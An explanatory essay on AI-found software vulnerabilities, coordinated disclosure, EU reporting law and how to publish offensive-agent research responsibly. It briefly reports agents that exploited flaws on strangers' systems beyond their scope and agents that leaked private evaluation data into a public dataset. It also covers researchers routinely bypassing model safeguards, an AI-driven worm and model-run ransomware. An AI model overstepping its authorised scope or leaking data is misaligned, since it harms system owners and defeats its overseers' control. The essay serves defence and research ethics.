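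OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free service for open-source projects, added more reports at the maintainers' request. On 5 November it sent curl one automated email with 45 claimed vulnerabilities and 23 ordinary bugs (Stenberg, *curl on OSS-Scanner*, 2026). Anthropic's analysis rated one of the vulnerabilities as medium severity and the rest as low. By 9 November curl had rejected 19 of the 34 it had made public, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine (VulnCheck, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026).

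The curl maintainers confirmed six of the 25 reports they assessed, or 24%, far better than the rate of under 5% in 2025. They still rejected about three for each one they confirmed. Stenberg points out that if curl had not asked for the scan, other people with capable agents would probably have found the same problems and reported them one by one.

### Thousands of reports without a known fix

Anthropic publishes a ledger of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that on 2 November 2026 the ledger had 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. On those figures, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the reported flaws.

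The true share is higher. Anthropic counts 629 flaws, about 12% of its reports, for which maintainers have released a fix. Cornelißen (2026) found in *Glasswing* that the ledger marks 217 of these 629 as fixed. The ledger also grew from 2,736 entries to 7,349 between early September and early November, so many maintainers probably had less than two months to respond.

Even so, more than 4,400 reports had no known fix. Some will turn out to be wrong, because Anthropic sent 3,225 directly to maintainers without an outside check. VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities, calls the project a "staggering failure". That is too harsh given how new many of the reports are, but VulnCheck is right that the number of fixes matters more than the number of findings.

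Anthropic's *About this dashboard* defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that the company itself recorded twice. The ledger's 1,654 duplicates therefore aren't evidence that other people are finding the same flaws first, though VulnCheck also treats them as a sign of this.

The backlog also includes flaws that have not been reported to maintainers. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 suspected flaws by 2 November. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and judged 6,009 to be real, including flaws that somebody had already reported and ones that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of the checked findings to maintainers. On 8 October it had reported about 29,000 suspected flaws and 6,000 checked, so the number of suspected flaws was growing more than 20 times as fast as the number checked.

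Disclosure deadlines start when a flaw is reported, so they don't apply to flaws still in this queue, which someone else could find at any time. A collection of thousands of real, unreported flaws in widely used software is also worth far more to a thief than the map of one ceramics shop, so a company that builds up such a queue has to guard it at least as carefully.

The ledger lets outsiders check Anthropic's record without exposing the flaws. For each finding, Anthropic first publishes a digest, or fingerprint, of the full report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the digest. When Anthropic later publishes the report, anyone can recompute the digest and confirm that the text hasn't changed.

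### What a finder owes the maintainers

A finder with an agent can produce reports much faster than volunteers can read them, so it is fair to expect the finder to do more of the work. That means four things:

- **A way to reproduce the flaw.** OpenAI's reports typically include steps or a small demonstration, the affected versions and, where feasible, a ready-made test environment. A report without any of this is only a suspicion.
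- **An honest ranking.** Maintainers need to know which report to read first. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly everything is urgent, the ranking is useless.
- **A proposed fix.** Anthropic includes one where it can, labelled to show where it came from. The finder should test the fix first, because agents often overrate their own repairs.
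- **A manageable pace.** Anthropic's policy is to agree on a rate with the maintainers before it sends a large batch. A finder with 45 flaws could send the worst five and wait.

Finders should also use the channel the project asks for. The curl team doesn't normally accept reports by email because it loses track of them. It also asks people to write briefly in their own words instead of pasting long AI-generated explanations. OpenAI avoids public trackers by default. That would be wrong for a minor flaw in curl, but OpenAI's policy is generally to follow the recipient's procedure.

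Checking every finding before reporting it means reporting fewer. Cornelißen runs a scanning service that confirms each flaw and sends proof with the report. The service has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 96 of them (80%). Comparing this with Anthropic's 12% is unfair in some ways, since the service is tiny and its reports may be older. But its 120 reports probably helped those projects more than a much larger number would have.

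The ceramics shop's owner can't write a patch for the shopping-cart program. To report a single flaw, the owner would only need to send the program's maker a clear description and steps that reproduce it, then answer any questions the maker asks.

### Reporting duties under EU law

Makers who sell software or connected devices in the European Union now have legal deadlines as well. The Cyber Resilience Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, has required them since 11 September 2026 to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. The reports go to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency:

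- an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the exploitation
- a fuller notification within 72 hours, including any steps users can take
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available

The maker must also inform affected users. Similar deadlines apply to severe incidents, such as an attacker tampering with the maker's update system, but the final report is due within a month of the notification. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small companies don't face fines for missing the 24-hour deadline.

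Under these rules, a maker doesn't have to report a flaw that its own testing agent finds. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw without the system owner's permission, and an authorised test isn't malicious and has that permission. It is less clear what would apply if an agent went outside its scope and exploited the flaw on a stranger's system, as agents did in July.

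Most of the Act's other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Makers will then need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. A maker that finds a flaw in a component of its product, including a free one, will have to tell the component's maintainer and share any fix it has written. Projects like curl could get even more reports, though more of them should come with a fix.

In October 2023, while the EU was drafting the 24-hour rule, dozens of security specialists warned in an open letter that it would give governments a running list of unfixed flaws, which spies could misuse and hackers could steal. The final Act lets a national team delay passing a report to other countries when there are good security reasons, including when the maker and the finder are still coordinating a fix. This reduces the number of copies, but the team that receives the report first still has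 to keep it safe.

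## Publishing research and reporting misuse without spreading the method

Coordinated disclosure works because the maker of a flawed product can fix it. But an agent that can break into many kinds of system has a general ability to find and exploit flaws, and no company can patch that. A researcher who builds such an agent therefore has no specific party to notify and no obvious date when publishing becomes safe.

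Happe and colleagues call ordinary disclosure "practically infeasible" for general-purpose agents. A researcher who writes an exploit for one product can keep it private until the fix is out, or even until users have installed it. Researchers can't hold back an agent until the flaws it might find are fixed, because nobody knows yet what those flaws are.

Researchers have no obvious party to notify about an agent's general ability to attack systems, but ordinary disclosure fits some of their other findings well. When an agent finds individual flaws, Happe and colleagues say researchers should report them in the usual way. When researchers find a way past a model's safeguards, they can tell the model's maker, who can respond.

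### Who could act on an early warning

When researchers warn a model's maker about dangerous abilities they have observed, it can adjust its filters, look for similar requests and close accounts. Researchers gave such a warning for three of the 54 papers that Happe and Cito (2025) reviewed in *Recognition Without Mitigation*. The warning helps only while attackers depend on the maker's own service. The maker of an open-weight model can improve the next version but can't change copies people have already downloaded.

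Governments can warn the operators of important systems and advise researchers. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, describes a worm (a program that copies itself from one machine to another) that uses AI to work out a separate attack for each machine. Before releasing the paper, the researchers told several Canadian government bodies about the threat and sought guidance from their university. These conversations influenced how they contained the worm, who may see the code and what they published. However, a government can't repair everyone's networks, and its own hackers may want the method.

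If an agent can attack almost any company, a private warning to all its likely targets would soon become public. Private warnings are more practical when the result is narrower. For example, researchers whose agent did unusually well against one kind of hospital software could first tell the software's makers, then an organization that shares threat information among hospitals.

Early notice can give people time to prepare, but it can't replace a fix. It is most useful when it includes a step the recipient can take, such as disconnecting a type of system from the internet.

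Guan and colleagues approached the Canadian bodies on their own initiative and invited other governments to contact them. That works for a well-connected university, but a small group may not know whom to call. Each government could instead run a standing early-warning channel with a published contact. The channel would need a deadline for the government's reply, so that a slow office could not delay a paper indefinitely. It would also need a rule on whether the government may use the method for its own attacks, because some researchers would not use the channel without one.

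### An author's choices

Suppose a university group builds an agent and tests it on 20 practice copies of small online shops. The agent breaks into 14 of them. The group wants to warn shop owners without giving thieves the agent.

A research group first has to decide what it wants to prove, because that determines how much of its method it has to publish. It can warn that an agent can now break into many shops of this kind without explaining how the agent works, but it has to describe its design to show that the design is better than others. A modest claim can also limit what the group builds. Guan and colleagues left out improvements that would have made their worm harder to detect, because they could show that the threat was real without them.

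The evidence should include failures, costs and test conditions, and an automatic check should confirm each break-in. Running more trials would strengthen the claim without revealing anything about the method to an attacker. With 14 successes in 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 48% to 85%. With 70 in 100, it would be about 60% to 78%.

The group then has to sort its material.

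| Material | Value to other researchers | Value to an attacker | Sensible default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success counts, costs and failures | They can judge the claim | Knowledge that such attacks work | Publish |
| Practice shops | They can test other agents and defences | Somewhere to practise | Publish if the flaws are invented or have long had fixes |
| The agent's code and instructions | They can repeat the experiment | A working tool | Share with vetted researchers |
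| Full logs | They can look for false successes | Worked examples of attacks | Publish redacted extracts |
| Flaws without a fix | Little until a fix exists | A way into real systems | Report to the maker and publish later |

*Baselines Before Architecture* (2026), a study of general coding agents on practice systems, mostly follows this pattern. It comes with per-attempt results and a few redacted logs, but not the full logs, which contain more ready-made attacks than anyone needs to repeat the study. It does include the test software's code, but this reveals fairly little because the coding agents the software runs were already available.

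Someone other than the authors should decide who may see the withheld material, because authors want people to use and cite their work. Happe and colleagues suggest borrowing from biology, where institutions review research that could help someone make a weapon. A review board could similarly assess hacking agents before publication and require that the most dangerous ones stay in isolated test environments.

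The group must also decide when to release the code, with no fix to wait for. It could set a date in advance or wait until shop owners can install a defence. If a similar agent is about to become public anyway, holding back the code will gain only a few weeks.

The group can't publish the warning without revealing that the agent works, and that alone may encourage an attacker to try. The autumn's campaigns had already revealed this for shops, but for a new kind of attack, knowing that it works could help an attacker more than anything else in the paper.

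### Three ways to release a dangerous result

The worm paper is the most restrictive of three recent examples. Guan and colleagues discuss its dual-use risks before the introduction. They left out the design of the agent's reasoning, its tools and some details of the results. For each omission, they considered how much it would hinder other researchers' understanding of the threat. They are keeping their code, settings and experimental data within the team, but the university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request the code. They plan to make the test environment public on publication and to document how they contained the worm.

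Wang and colleagues designed *ExploitGym*, the benchmark of 898 real flaws, so that other people could rerun it. They packaged every configuration in containers, which are self-contained copies of the software and its settings. The flaws came mostly from public collections, and each has a patch, so there was less to keep secret.

Even so, an outsider can't easily repeat the main results. Wang and colleagues ran the main tests under AI companies' trusted-access programmes with the models' safeguards off, and obtained the Mythos Preview results in collaboration with Anthropic. Someone who had the whole benchmark but only an ordinary account would get different results, because the safeguards would stop many of the runs.

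Heldt and colleagues, who compared attack and repair on nonpublic flaws, identify the five software environments only by labels. Naming software with an unfixed flaw would tell attackers where to look. They also withhold their private test inputs and detailed scoring rules, which keeps future models from learning the answers from the internet. The software's names could be published once the makers have fixed the flaws, but the test inputs would lose much of their value if published.

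Keeping the scoring rules private makes some results hard to interpret. In two of the environments, the average repair score was zero, and readers can't tell whether the repairs were that bad or the scoring was too strict. Heldt and colleagues designed checks of their scoring programs using the flawed software, a reference repair and a deliberately broken version, but an outside team can't repeat those checks without the private material.

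Each restriction suits its subject fairly well. The flaws in *ExploitGym* already have fixes, and the makers of the nonpublic software can still fix theirs, but nobody can patch the general ability behind the worm. The worm paper requires the most trust from readers, because they had neither the code nor the test environment when the preprint came out.

### What withholding costs

When researchers withhold code and logs, their mistakes go uncorrected for longer. If an agent wrongly reported three of its 14 break-ins, a reader would need the logs to notice. Governments may also base rules on a result that nobody outside the team has checked.

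*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) argues for open release because reproducibility and transparency are crucial and regulators need evidence. It adds that human testing is expensive and many organisations can't get access to closed agents, so an open agent could help those that now have neither. It also argues that one more agent adds very little risk, because others are already public and such tools are easy to build.

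The argument that publishing adds little risk is reasonable for a single weak agent, but almost every author can make it. If 20 groups each publish a small improvement, attackers get all 20. Authors may also underestimate what their own work adds, so they should first compare it with a free coding agent.

Partial access can preserve some of the benefits of full publication. The group with the shop-testing agent could give its code to one independent team under an agreement, and that team could publish whether it got the same result. The group could also publish a cryptographic hash of its logs now, as Anthropic does for its unpublished findings. Neither step would give an attacker anything useful. Vetting favours researchers at well-known institutions, so the board should have a way to admit people without those connections.

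Authors must also protect what they withhold. Heldt and colleagues note that OpenAI's agents copied private evaluation data into a public dataset in the July incident. Guan and colleagues asked university officials to help defend their equipment.

### What 54 papers reported about ethics

Happe and Cito checked how researchers handle these questions. Their study first appeared in 2025, and its current version covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 that each introduce an agent for penetration testing. They found 35 by searching an academic database and 19 by following citations of two early papers. They scored each paper on 11 points, based on a US government-sponsored guide to research ethics and the 2026 rules of six security conferences.

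| What the paper reported | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures to keep the experiment safe | 49 | 91% |
| That others could misuse the agent | 31 | 57% |
| Public release of the agent's code | 21 | 39% |
| Any advice for defenders | 17 | 31% |
| Deliberately getting past a model's safeguards | 9 | 17% |
| A concrete countermeasure against misuse | 8 | 15% |
| Withholding or restricting the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
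| Telling a model's maker about a way past its safeguards | 0 | 0% |

Happe and Cito conclude that researchers recognise the danger about four times as often as they report a concrete countermeasure. A concrete countermeasure here means reporting a flaw or a way past safeguards, restricting access, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Most of the safety measures in these papers protect the laboratory and its test systems, not people whom someone later attacks with the same agent.

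The size of the gap depends on the definitions. Another 23 papers didn't say whether the code was available, and some of those authors may have kept it private for safety. Under Happe and Cito's most generous definition, which counts all unreleased code and all general security advice as countermeasures, 52 papers showed some awareness of the danger and 38 had a countermeasure, a ratio of less than 1.4 to 1. Happe and Cito acknowledge that their study can measure only what authors wrote down.

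The zero in the last row is harder to excuse, because the model's maker is identifiable and may be able to close a way past its safeguards, so ordinary disclosure fits. Happe and Cito think researchers have come to see such bypasses as a routine part of the work. The practice goes back to the two early papers whose citations they followed, one of them their own. They call for a common procedure that gives model makers time to respond before a bypass becomes widely known.

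Only two papers pointed out that better models would make their agents more dangerous. Of the 27 papers that released code or attack instructions, 70% mentioned misuse, compared with 44% of the rest.

### Making dual-use statements more specific

All six conferences can now reject a paper that ignores their ethics rules. USENIX Security's rules are the most demanding. Its authors must say whom the work affects, weigh the harms and benefits, explain why they went ahead, and either reduce each harm or list it as unresolved. Most of the 54 papers predate these rules, and only 20 have the separate ethics section that two of the six conferences, USENIX Security and IEEE S&P, require.

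Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because authors can satisfy most of them by describing the harm well. Their checklist also requires authors to explain how better models would change the assessment, report any bypass to the model's maker, and tell defenders how to protect themselves against the agent.

Happe and colleagues propose that each paper include a structured dual-use assessment covering how much the work helps defenders compared with attackers, what safeguards it has, whether the authors can reverse the release, and how easily someone could use the agent. They also want authors to explain which actions their scaffold refuses and what happens if someone modifies it.

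Honest answers about the shop-testing agent would fit on half a page. A user could delete every safeguard in the code, the authors could not take the code back, and anyone with a model account could run it within an hour. Those answers would make full release hard to justify. The comparison between defenders and attackers is less reliable, because nobody can measure it well and authors will tend to favour their own work. Reviewers should at least ask how the agent compares with a free coding agent.

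### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies had told the US government first and consulted it closely on what to make public and when.

| Made public | Withheld |
|---|---|
| Some of the cryptography in use has weaknesses | Which algorithms have them |
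| The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics | The methods |
| Both companies found them in recent months | The exact dates |
| They are not an immediate threat to the public | The technical details behind that assessment |

The weaknesses don't affect the US standards for post-quantum cryptography, newer methods meant to withstand quantum computers. A company can switch to these methods without knowing which old algorithm is weak. This makes the case much easier than that of a testing agent, because no comparable replacement would protect everyone from an agent that is good at finding flaws. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged operators of national security systems to switch faster (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). Anthropic and OpenAI have moved their own deadline for switching from several years away to the first half of 2027.

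The secrecy still caused problems. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that the government's early warnings were vague enough to cause confusion. Experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. That is compatible with the later statement, since a weakness can make an attack easier without making it practical, but outsiders had no way to judge the danger. An organisation that uses several algorithms also doesn't know which systems to move first. Because the dates are secret, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that they reported the weaknesses "promptly".

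Withholding a method works only if everyone who knows it withholds it. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) covers what Fortune called a rare joint statement by the two competitors. If either company had published its methods, the other's silence would have achieved little. The companies point out that American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so someone else could discover the details and publish them at any time.

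The statement gives no date for publishing the rest. The companies could wait until the most important systems have switched to new methods, but the switch wouldn't protect old messages. If the weakness made it possible, a spy who had stored encrypted messages could still read them years later. Some of the details may therefore need to stay private even after the switch.

By contrast, Anthropic published its findings on lattice cryptography, a family of methods that includes some of the new standards, on 30 November. Neither company has explained how it decides what to publish, but the decision probably depends on how close an attack is to being practical. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, writes that the published attack would need quantum computing resources of "astronomical proportions" to threaten systems in use.

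### Goldwasser's objection to slowing research

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing research. People trust a cryptographic system because many experts have tried to break it and failed, so less research would give people less reason to trust these systems. Goldwasser also argues that mathematical discoveries can't be confined to one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries could continue the research if legitimate researchers stopped.

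Goldwasser co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in public confidence in cryptography. The argument is still strong, because Anthropic and OpenAI found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others with similar models could find them too. The companies cite Goldwasser in their statement and say finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

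The argument is weaker if only a few laboratories have models good enough to make such discoveries. In that case a short pause might delay everyone, and each new discovery would be one more secret for a thief to steal before the switch is complete. But a pause would also leave defenders unaware of existing weaknesses. Continuing the work with a small team and strict access controls seems better than stopping, provided the team can keep its results safe.

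Much of this also applies to testing agents, since defenders need to know what agents can do. But a cryptographer can hope to replace a weak algorithm and then publish. A group that keeps an attack agent's design secret may never reach a point where publishing is similarly safe, so it needs to review its decision regularly.

### What a report of misuse should leave out

A security company that investigates an attack has to decide how much of it to describe. The open Cairn panels that Snorre Fagerland found were full of victims' secrets. Fagerland redacted the secrets heavily, kept the panels' addresses private until someone could take the panels down, and did not name the legitimate testers.

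The report still gives defenders plenty of useful information, including the number of panels, the network that hosted most of the activity, the types of business under attack and the rule for choosing them. A Japanese shop with 500,000 visits could tell from the rule that it was a likely target. The rule is of little use to a new attacker, who can easily invent another one.

Redaction protected the victims only from people who relied on the report, because anyone else could also look for the open panels. Reuters examined the attacker's Cairn records itself and identified the victims, according to the story in Claims Journal. Warning the victims and closing the panels quickly is therefore more important than careful redaction.

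Reuters named Deere, SharkNinja and Cummins and printed their replies. Naming the companies alerted customers to the break-ins and forced the companies to respond. Their replies were also part of the little outside evidence that the agents' recorded successes were real. But other attackers also learned where to look, while Cummins was still investigating.

Reuters contacted the companies before publishing and did not name two smaller businesses that had confirmed break-ins. It was sensible to treat small businesses differently. A shop with six employees, if named, might attract more attackers than it could handle, and it could tell its customers directly. A large manufacturer can deal with the attention and has many customers who may need to know.

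### What AI companies' misuse reports give defenders

AI companies can see evidence that victims and security researchers cannot, such as an attacker's prompts and which requests the model refused. Happe and colleagues reviewed reports of misuse that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2024 and the first half of 2025. In those reports, attackers mainly used models to gather information, write and debug malware, and produce deceptive messages. They rarely used the models for new kinds of attack.

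That finding is now too old to describe what attackers do, but the reports did give defenders some early warning. In June 2025, OpenAI reported that attackers were starting to look into penetration testing with language models. About a year later, in July 2026, researchers documented JadePuffer, the first known ransomware operation that a model carried out entirely. Ransomware locks a victim's data until the victim pays.

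Each AI company can see only how its own models are used. The attacker who targeted the online shops appeared to use both DeepSeek and Anthropic's Claude Code, so neither company could have seen all the model requests. An attacker who runs an open-weight model privately won't appear in any model maker's records. Security companies and victims have to supply the missing evidence, and AI companies could help by sharing the dates and targets of an attack with them before publishing a report.

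A useful report describes which kinds of organisation attackers are targeting, which weaknesses they use and what signs they leave, so that defenders can respond. It can leave out the wording that got a model to cooperate, because the model's maker needs it but few defenders do. The owner of the ceramics shop could act on a warning that agents are getting in through forgotten admin pages without knowing what the attackers typed.
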